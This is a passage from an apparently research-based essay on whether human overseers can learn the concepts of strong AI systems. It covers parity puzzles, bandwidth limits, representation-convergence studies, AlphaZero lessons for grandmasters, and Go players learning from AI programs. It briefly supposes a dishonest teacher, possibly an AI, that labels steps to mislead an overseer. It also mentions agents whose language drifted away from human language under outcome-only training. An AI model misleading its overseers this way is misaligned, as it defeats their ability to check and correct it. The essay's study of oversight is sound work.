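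Finding the ten positions is another matter, because being nearly right is worthless. Somebody who has identified nine of them will still predict the label no better than a coin toss, since the tenth bit reverses the answer half the time. Nothing tells her that she is getting close. If she searches blindly, she faces every way of choosing 10 positions from 100:

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

She can test any one of these subsets quickly. The right one will match about 90% of the labels, and any other will match about half. In 50 examples, the right subset will get roughly 45 matches and a wrong one roughly 25, and a wrong one will get 36 or more only about once in 800 tries. A few dozen examples are therefore enough to judge a single proposal, wherever it came from. About 200 examples would almost certainly be enough for a blind search to identify the right subset among all 17 trillion,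 but no one has time to try them all.

Now suppose that a teacher adds labels for the steps. The first extra label gives the parity of the first chosen bit alone, which is just its value. The next gives the parity of the first two chosen bits, the next that of the first three, and so on, with the same amount of noise in each. To find the first position, the learner compares the first extra label with each of the 100 bits. She then has 99 candidates for the second position, 98 for the third and 91 for the last, so the most she will ever have to test is

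100 + 99 + 98 + … + 91 = 955

With about a hundred examples, she is unlikely to be misled by a wrong candidate that fits them by chance. If each test takes her an hour by hand, she will finish within six months of full-time work, whereas the blind search would take her about two billion years of working around the clock.

A computer that tests a million subsets a second can complete the blind search for this version of the puzzle in 200 days. An unaided person could not, but could check the computer's answer in an afternoon. In larger versions, blind search is infeasible for the computer too. With 20 hidden positions among 1,000, there are more than 10⁴¹ subsets, but a learner with labelled steps still has at most 19,810 candidates to test.

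The puzzle also shows how easily people can overestimate difficulty. If none of the labels were wrong, nobody would need either the blind search or the teacher. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. Each example then gives an equation

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = label

in which only odd and even matter. Slightly more than a hundred examples give enough equations to find all the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, the school method of subtracting equations from one another until each contains a single unknown. This takes a computer about a million elementary steps, which is next to nothing.

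Noise spoils the method because combining equations also combines their errors. If the noise is light, a computer can still succeed by repeatedly picking 100 examples at random, since some draws will contain only correct labels. With one label in ten wrong, that happens about once in 38,000 draws, which is often enough. With 1,000 bits, it happens less than once in 10⁴⁵ draws. So 1.7 × 10¹³ is only what one inefficient method requires, and someone who sees a number like this and concludes that a concept is unlearnable may have overlooked elimination.

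### What the theorems add

Neural networks have trouble with the same puzzle. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is simply their product. They explain that a product of many bits is hard for training methods that follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error. While the network knows nothing about the product, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits belong to it. A sum of products that grows one bit at a time, which they call a staircase function, is different:

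S(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

Its last term is the product of all ten bits. But the first term depends on a single bit, which a network can learn immediately, and each later term has only one more bit than the one before.

Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on both functions, with 10 relevant bits among 30 and identical settings. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms roughly in order from shortest to longest. On the product alone, it never did better than guessing. An ordinary laptop could try all of the about 30 million ways to choose 10 bits from 30, so the failure reflects how networks learn more than the size of the problem.

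They also proved a general theorem about functions of +1s and −1s, all of which can be written as weighted sums of products of their inputs. A function has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more inputs in its sum, the sum also includes a product of all but one of those inputs, and if no weight is extremely large or small. A suitable network can approximately learn any function with this property, using time and data that grow only polynomially in the number of inputs, the number of products and the limit on the weights. The proof uses an unusual network, which squares the input to each neuron and is trained one layer at a time. For more ordinary networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

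In a staircase function, the easy steps are part of the function being learned. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied what happens when a teacher supplies them, as in the puzzle. The task is to compute the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string of length d. If the training data include the intermediate results, a simple network that produces its output one piece at a time can reach an arbitrarily low error rate in a number of training updates polynomial in d. Each output then depends on only a few numbers that the network already has. If the data include only the final answer, the error rate stays close to one half for nearly every choice of the hidden bits, unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

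These theorems are about networks trained in particular ways, not about people, who notice patterns, form hypotheses and sometimes invent something like Gaussian elimination. But the lone parity is hard for people for the same reason, since they can't tell when they have made partial progress. It seems reasonable to expect that people can work towards a real machine concept if they can tell that a rough version is better than nothing, but will need someone to guide them if the concept is useless until complete.

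### Who supplies the steps

In the puzzle, only someone who already knew the hidden positions could label the steps. Teachers provide the steps for human knowledge. They can arrange a course in differential equations because earlier mathematicians found an order in which each idea follows from the last. No person has already worked out a machine concept, so the steps have to come from the machine or from researchers who study it.

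In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that people divide problems into subgoals because they have so little computing power. A system with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end without subgoals, so it may not have any. Griffiths mentions Go experts who found the play of recent programs alien, and thinks this is because some of the moves had no recognisable goal behind them and were just the ones most likely to lead to a small advantage much later. If a system found the ten hidden positions in the parity problem by testing trillions of subsets, a researcher could take it apart completely and would find no partial parities.

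Someone who already knows the ten positions can overcome this obstacle. She can put them in any order and make up the steps, or just read out the list, which is far quicker. Picking one subset out of 1.7 × 10¹³ takes only about 44 bits, so the finished rule would fit on a label. Nobody can read out most interesting concepts this way, because they are spread over many weights or because, as with Harth's cognitive primitives, the learner has to acquire a skill and cannot just memorise a rule. Someone then has to invent a sequence of intermediate concepts that the system itself may never have used. This is a separate research problem, and solving the original one does not automatically solve it.

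The steps also have to start low enough. Abbe and colleagues consider staircases without their lower steps, which begin with a product of many bits. They conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn these, even though each remaining step is still only one bit longer than the last. Similarly, an expert's explanation that builds gradually from her own level can be useless to a beginner, and an AI system's explanation could fail an overseer in the same way. When a staircase without its lower steps runs up to the product of every input, a different kind of algorithm can learn it by starting at the top and removing one bit at a time. A person faced with a machine concept might likewise get further by starting from the finished behaviour and simplifying it.

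A learner can sometimes use a teacher's steps to find an answer without trusting the teacher, because she can check the answer independently. Suppose a dishonest teacher labels the steps to lead her to the wrong ten positions. If she tests the result on 50 examples whose final labels come from another source, she will almost certainly find that it fails. This check requires independent labels and an error common enough to appear among them.

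### How much a person can take in

Even an ideal teacher is constrained by what a person can take in. Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from. People also cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so they depend on speech, pictures and demonstrations. AI systems have neither restriction. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on more than 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, which Griffiths calculates would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud without a break. Developers can copy the trained model directly onto another machine.

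A rough calculation gives some idea of the gap. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate, from tasks such as typing, that people process information at about 10 bits a second when they act on it. Suppose an overseer studies one system for 16 hours a day, every day for 30 years, and never forgets anything. She will take in

10 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 30 ≈ 6 × 10⁹ bits

John Morris and colleagues estimate that language models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters could then hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, nearly 600 times as much. The overseer would need about 17,000 years to absorb that much at her rate.

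Both figures are debatable. The eyes and ears take in far more than 10 bits a second, and some of that input may shape a person's skills without passing through anything as slow as typing. Morris and colleagues worked with much smaller models, so applying their figure to a trillion parameters is an extrapolation. Their figure also measures how much a model can store, and a good part of what a large model stores is presumably names, dates and quotations that have little to do with its concepts. But the gap is so wide that it would remain after large corrections. Even if the overseer could use a million hours, longer than almost anyone lives, she would reach only 1% of the total.

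Nobody will ever memorize a large model. A team could divide it up, as the maintainers of the Linux kernel divide their code, and about 600 people spending 30 years each could in principle cover all of it. But each person would know less than a five-hundredth of the model, and they would have to explain their parts to one another at 10 bits a second.

The calculation applies to copying a model, but an overseer usually needs only a much shorter account that is still good enough to predict or judge what the model does. Such an account can be extremely short. The thirty-fold tent can be described in one line. The rule for the ten hidden bits takes 44 bits to state, or a little over four seconds of the overseer's attention, whereas a table of the label for every possible input would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

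Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which computers have shown can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves. They memorise anywhere from a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first. This takes more than twice as many moves as the solutions in the table, but the whole method fits in a short booklet and a person can learn it.

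An overseer who learns an account like this gives up some accuracy, just as the solvers give up 30 moves, because by Rao's theorem an account much simpler than the system must be wrong about some inputs. A good short account may also not exist for a given network, and the limit of 10 bits a second doesn't affect how hard it would be to find. For example, a person can read the answer to the parity puzzle in four seconds but could take two billion years to find it without help.

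## Whether stronger systems' concepts move away from human ones

How much an overseer has to learn also depends on how far a system's concepts are from her own. She may need to learn only a few new ones if the best systems tend to converge on roughly the concepts people already have, but she will have more to learn with every new model if systems move away from human concepts as they improve.

Olah guessed that models' concepts would move closer to human ones as models got stronger, and later move away. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes his curve of how easy models are to interpret as their strength increases. The curve starts high, because a very simple model such as a linear regression has a few numbers with obvious meanings. Then it drops. Olah's theory is that somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only partly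 match the real ones. Larger models can express the real concepts, and the curve rises again. For example, he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image network. Around human level the curve falls again, as the concepts stay crisp but become alien.

### Doubts about the curve

Most of the argument has been about the dip in the middle. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that it exists in language models. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that transformers with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are very hard. Christiano was "a bit skeptical" too. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* he worried that as models grow, their most readable parts get easier to understand while their least readable parts get harder. If so, a researcher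 who judges by the best examples will see progress while the rest of the network gets worse. (Christiano added that he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability, and Olah had a lot.)

Olah later replied that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017, from a vague intuition based on a handful of image networks. He also listed other possible explanations for the dip that have little to do with the quality of the concepts. Small networks may overfit, meaning they learn quirks of their training examples, and this seems to make features less readable. Larger networks have more neurons, so they may not have to represent as many features with the same neurons.

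The curve's final descent matters most to an overseer, but nobody in these exchanges had evidence about it. The curve also depends on "human level" being a single point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any ranking of systems on one scale of intelligence is arbitrary, because the same system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. At best, there may be a separate curve for each subject. An overseer could then find a model's concepts familiar when the model drafts a letter but alien when it designs a drug.

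### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three conjectures by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher: that in most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a small summary; that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries; and that everyday human concepts such as "tree" are mostly summaries of this sort. A litre of air illustrates the first conjecture. It contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume to predict what it will do, because collisions scramble nearly all the other information before it can make a difference at a distance.

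An overseer needs the claim about human concepts to hold, as well as the other two, because machines might all find the same natural summaries, including some that people have not found yet. Entropy, for example, was a property of gases long before anyone had the concept. The hypothesis is therefore more reassuring about everyday objects than about advanced science.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they train on pictures, text or something else. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

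They prove this for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity it assigns to two observations, a and b, approaches

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. The value is high if the two turn up together more often than chance would predict. If every picture and every caption corresponded to exactly one event in the world, a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would end up with the same similarities. Real data don't satisfy this condition, since one caption can fit many pictures.

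To test real models, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They showed the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they listed the k items that the vision model places closest to it, V(i), and the k that the language model places closest, L(i). The score is the average overlap:

score = average over i of |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

A score of 1 means the two models always choose the same neighbours. Chance gives about 0.01 with the 1,024 items and ten neighbours used here. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most differences still unexplained. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more closely.

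Little of this evidence concerns people. In language models trained only on text, the distances between representations of colours closely match how similar the colours look to people, although the text was written by people who could see.

### The retests of 2026

Stronger models are usually wider (their layers produce longer lists of numbers) and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that both width and depth can raise similarity scores when there is no real similarity. On many measures, long lists look somewhat alike by chance when compared on too few examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

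Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and find the best match again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold that meaningless matches seldom exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about how close they are.

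You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that this agreement extends beyond near neighbours. For each model, they joined all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links each pair of models shared. The overlap generally increased with the models' ability, even after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement was much weaker and the trend flattened.

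A more damaging test used far more pictures. With only 1,024 to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

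The lower score is still thousands of times the chance level. But these models agree mainly on broad categories, whereas models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions brought the two types of model closer, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so details missing from the captions probably don't fully explain the remaining gap.

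They also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models resembled vision models less closely than the trend predicted, and the resemblance seemed to be levelling off. On tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have also not agreed on what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. Nearest-neighbour scores leave this open because they do not test whether a model uses the structure or can misrepresent something with it.

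### Image networks that moved away from people

If brains also approximate a shared model of reality, better networks should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives this prediction for language models. Researchers have years of data on vision networks, whose resemblance to brains grew for a while and then shrank.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. The human data came mainly from an online game in which a player reveals the parts of a picture that she thinks identify the object, and a network tries to name the object from those parts. People mostly chose the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. For each of 84 image networks, the researchers calculated which pixels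 most influenced its answer and scored how well these matched people's choices, with 100% set at the level of agreement between people.

DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network named 85.8% of the objects correctly, but its agreement with people was only 22%, no better than that of a network that got 63% right. These figures may overstate the agreement, because only half of the networks scored higher than a single average map of people's choices, which mostly marks the middle of the picture.

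Recordings from monkeys show a similar reversal. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reviews attempts to use the internal numbers of image networks to predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved as networks became more accurate, until accuracy on a standard set of pictures reached about 70%. At that level, the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' activity. More accurate networks did worse. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a 2019 network. However, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) acknowledges that many aspects of primate behaviour are still easier to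 predict from larger and more accurate networks.

This is good evidence that more accurate image networks rely on different cues from people, but weaker evidence that they use alien concepts. Some of the cues are backgrounds, watermarks and printed labels, which people understand but don't use to recognise a dog. Linsley and colleagues describe other strategies as inscrutable, but a low match with people doesn't show which strategies are inscrutable. The maps of influential pixels are also imperfect. McGrath and colleagues cite research in which some similar maps looked the same for a trained network and an untrained one. The monkey recordings don't depend on such maps, which makes the overall finding more credible.

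The drift is also partly reversible. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an extra penalty whenever their maps differed from people's, and the networks became more accurate and relied on features more like those people use. Linsley and colleagues report that this training also improved the match with monkey neurons. So high accuracy in recognising objects does not require an unhuman strategy; ordinary training just does not favour a human one. But developers can add such a penalty only where people have a strategy to copy, and nobody could mark the parts of a chemical sequence that show how a protein will fold.

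### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a more direct test, because it plays better than any person and never saw a human game. When McGrath and colleagues chose it, the best examples of human concepts in networks came from systems that had learned from human data and were no better than people at their tasks. One of the most complicated concepts they looked for was the overall score that Stockfish 8, an older chess program, gives a position. Its programmers wrote the formula for this score by hand, combining such things as king safety, threats and how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues measured the probe's success by

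r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

After 64,000 of a million training steps, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's twenty layers onward. A second training run gave much the same results.

Any chess player can follow the reason for some of the probe's worst errors. Those errors included twelve positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network has to allow for some captures itself.

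Other results look more like the start of Olah's final descent. In the later layers, the match with Stockfish's concept of material imbalance, which compares the two sides' pieces, got worse after about 100,000 training steps. The probes barely detected some other concepts, many of them about pawns. AlphaZero may have replaced the human idea of material with a better one, or it may store much the same idea in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. McGrath's method cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also used only positions from human games, so it could easily miss concepts that matter in positions people rarely reach. Schut and colleagues, who later taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, found that AlphaZero's own games contain features absent from human games.

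### How these findings fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because models can become more like one another without becoming more like people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained systems could learn the same distinction even though people have no adequate concept for it. This may be happening in strong vision models, which grow more alike while the most accurate ones become less like people. Such convergence would still help overseers, because a concept that researchers translated in one system would help them with the next.

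The studies also examine different levels of detail. A vision model and a language model can both classify two pictures as cars but differ in which cars they rate as most alike. A network can also classify every dog correctly while relying on the grass in the pictures.

How far a system's concepts move from human ones probably depends heavily on its training data. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, which they could hardly do well without tracking the distinctions people make. The familiar concepts found in them are therefore weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways. AlphaZero was given the rules of each game but no games played by people. A system trained on raw scientific measurements may have even less to tie it to human concepts, and Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a special purpose might not converge with the rest. A language model could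 also drift from human concepts if later training rewarded it only for results, as happened to the communicating agents that abandoned human language.

Systems that learn from raw data can still use concepts that people understand. A commenter on Christiano's post describes a network that examines electron microscope images of brain tissue and identifies which neurotransmitter a neuron uses, something people did not know how to do. The researchers suspect that the network picks up on slight differences in the size and shape of vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold the neurotransmitter. If they are right, the network relies on a difference that people can easily describe, even though they could not do the task themselves.

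### What would decide the matter

The useful measure is how much of a system's ability depends on concepts that people cannot learn, and whether this grows as the system gets stronger. Comparing models with one another cannot show whether their concepts become alien, and neither can probing for concepts that people already have.

Researchers could measure it on a series of versions of one system, from well below human level to well above it. In each version, they would look for representations by starting from the network, and confirm by altering each one that the system uses it. People would then get a fixed amount of time and help to learn what it represents. They would pass if they could predict, in new cases, when the representation becomes active and what changes when someone alters it. The result for each version would be

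untranslated share = (ability lost without the representations people failed to learn) / (ability lost without all the representations found)

This share should start to rise somewhere around human level if Olah is right, and stay low if Wentworth is right about human concepts as well as machine ones. The trend across versions would be informative, but the exact figure would mean little, because switching off many representations at once can do more damage than their separate effects suggest.

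AlphaZero would be a convenient place to start, because McGrath's team has saved versions of it from throughout training and researchers can test the network's judgement alone by switching off the search. They would then need to repeat the measurement on a language model and on a system trained on scientific data, since a result from chess might not carry over. None of the studies of convergence or divergence includes this measurement.

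## What happened when people were taught machine concepts

Schut and colleagues directly tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. They taught some of AlphaZero's to four of the world's strongest chess players, and all four improved. Go provides a much larger, unplanned test, because its professionals have studied superhuman programs since 2016 and databases hold millions of their moves from before and after that year.

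### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut's team wanted concepts that nobody had named, so it could not start from a list. It started from AlphaZero's choices. Before each move, the program's search explores one line of play that it ends up choosing and many others that it rejects. If there is a plan behind the chosen line, some pattern in the network should be stronger along that line than along the others. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers, z, at each step t of both lines. They then looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

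v · z(chosen line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t) for every step t

The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. For a plan that aims to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points leaves fewer directions that fit by chance.

The positions came from AlphaZero's own games, at points where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other. A concept that matters in such positions is probably one AlphaZero learned late.

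Many of the directions found this way are useless, because they apply to a single position or correspond to something every player knows. The researchers therefore used two filters. For the first, they chose as a student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to copy the finished network on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students taught this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students taught with concept positions played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

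But these students also did better than the comparison students on random positions. Part of what they learned was probably just better chess.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from a limited number of patterns, k:

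novelty = (error with patterns from human games) − (error with patterns from AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the human patterns for every k. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, although the positions were no more varied. The filter compares games, not what players know, so a grandmaster might already know a concept that passed but rarely comes up in human games.

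### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. The grandmaster then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and calculated continuation, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests. They never named or described the concepts, and gave each player a different set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

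In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first, then retreats it to e3 when a black pawn attacks it from h6. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position, but White would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

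Another puzzle on the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
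| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before being taught the concepts and 24 of 51 afterward. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error seems too small for the published counts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error implies. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in eighteen.

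The study also had no control group of players. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with grandmasters, who look for such moves all the time. It remains a serious possibility, because the student networks picked up general skill from the same kind of lesson. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a world-class player can come closer to AlphaZero's choices after studying twelve to sixteen examples, but much weaker evidence that the player has learned the particular concept behind the examples.

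### Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learned most from the programs there. For every move, the superhuman program KataGo found the move it would have played and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two:

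decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from that of every earlier game in the database:

novelty = 60 − (number of that move)

A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 therefore scores 50, and one that leaves them at move 20 scores 40.

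The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, even though new moves become harder to find as the database of past games grows. Before the programs appeared, the first new move of a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. New moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

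Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a program, and suggests that people are copying the programs' solutions. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the whole improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players even improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as though these games had taken place before 2016.

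These tests rule out the possibility that a player is simply replaying a memorised game, but they are less effective at ruling out partial copying. A position can be new as a whole while one corner of the board contains a sequence that every professional has studied. A player who half remembers the program's choice may also play a different move that is nearly as good. But choosing the right studied sequence for a new position requires some judgement of the rest of the board. The improvement probably includes a good deal of imitation and some understanding, and we cannot tell from move records alone how much of each.

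An earlier study offers a clue about how the players learned. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from three periods. AlphaGo's games showed people only its moves, and the professionals barely improved in the year and a half after its victory. They improved clearly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero appeared. It displayed the moves it was considering, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the continuation it expected. Professionals doing military service, who had little access to such programs, showed no clear improvement. (They could play at most about one tournament a month, though, so a small improvement might have gone unnoticed.)

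The three researchers conclude that people learn from seeing a program's reasoning, not from its moves alone. This would fit with how labelled intermediate steps help learners. Karlsson, in an essay on the same findings, is not sure the explanation is right. A simpler difference between Leela Zero and AlphaGo is that players could ask Leela Zero about any position, as often as they liked. Even if it had shown only moves, they would have had far more examples to learn from, many from their own mistakes.

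The Korean professionals improved only in each player's first 50 moves of a game. Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that younger players improved more and that less skilled players gained more from the programs. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement in that study levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

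Professionals have studied with the programs for years but still play far below their level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Much of this gap may come from search, so it does not measure how many concepts people still lack.

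### Findings from scientific models

Go players learned mostly from what the programs did. Scientists have also learned from networks by working out which details of the data the networks respond to.

Biologists who map a fly's brain want to know which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, because this largely determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, electron microscope images don't directly show which one it is, and biologists had to rely on genetic techniques and antibodies. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network on images of synapses (the junctions between neurons) whose transmitter was already known. Experts saw no obvious cue in these images, but the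 network picked the correct transmitter out of six for 87% of individual synapses and 94% of neurons.

A neuron has many synapses, so combining the network's answers for them should correct most of the mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote over just eleven synapses would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual figure of 94% suggests that the network consistently misclassifies certain neurons, perhaps because their synapses resemble those of another type.

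*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a way to find out what such a network relies on. A second network redraws the image of a synapse so that the first assigns it to a different transmitter, while changing as little else as possible. Researchers compare the two images and copy only the patches that seem most likely to matter from the redrawn image into the original. If the first network changes its answer, those patches contain something it uses. With methods of this kind, Eckstein and colleagues found slight but statistically significant differences in fine structure between synapses with different transmitters. This fits the earlier suspicion that the network was using the vesicles.

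People therefore learned something from the network that they had not noticed in the images. But a difference that appears on average across many synapses may not help someone much when she looks at a single one. She would have to weigh several slight differences at once, as the network does, and knowing what they are does not teach her to do this.

More recently, in *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou studied ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They used sparse autoencoders to separate its internal numbers into features. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern that marks a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that a standard database did not list as having the pattern. A second database, which identifies such patterns by other methods, confirmed that the protein has it.

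In both cases people could state what they learned in terms they already used, so these discoveries provide little evidence about concepts that have no human equivalent. A feature representing such a concept would also be harder to confirm, because no existing database would list it.

Tested results like these are still fairly rare. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite the chess study as an example of interpretability work that led to a specific action, with evidence that the action helped. They describe several proposals for checking scientific models as concrete but not yet validated, and call translating a network's internal signals into meaningful concepts "a critical bottleneck".

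### Words that work on machines

With a language model, researchers can simply ask what a concept means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the case for coining new words to the test with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. As in their earlier work, the researchers added new words and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted the new word's list until asking for "a [new word] answer" produced the intended kind of response, such as a single sentence, flattery or a wrong answer. They scored each word by

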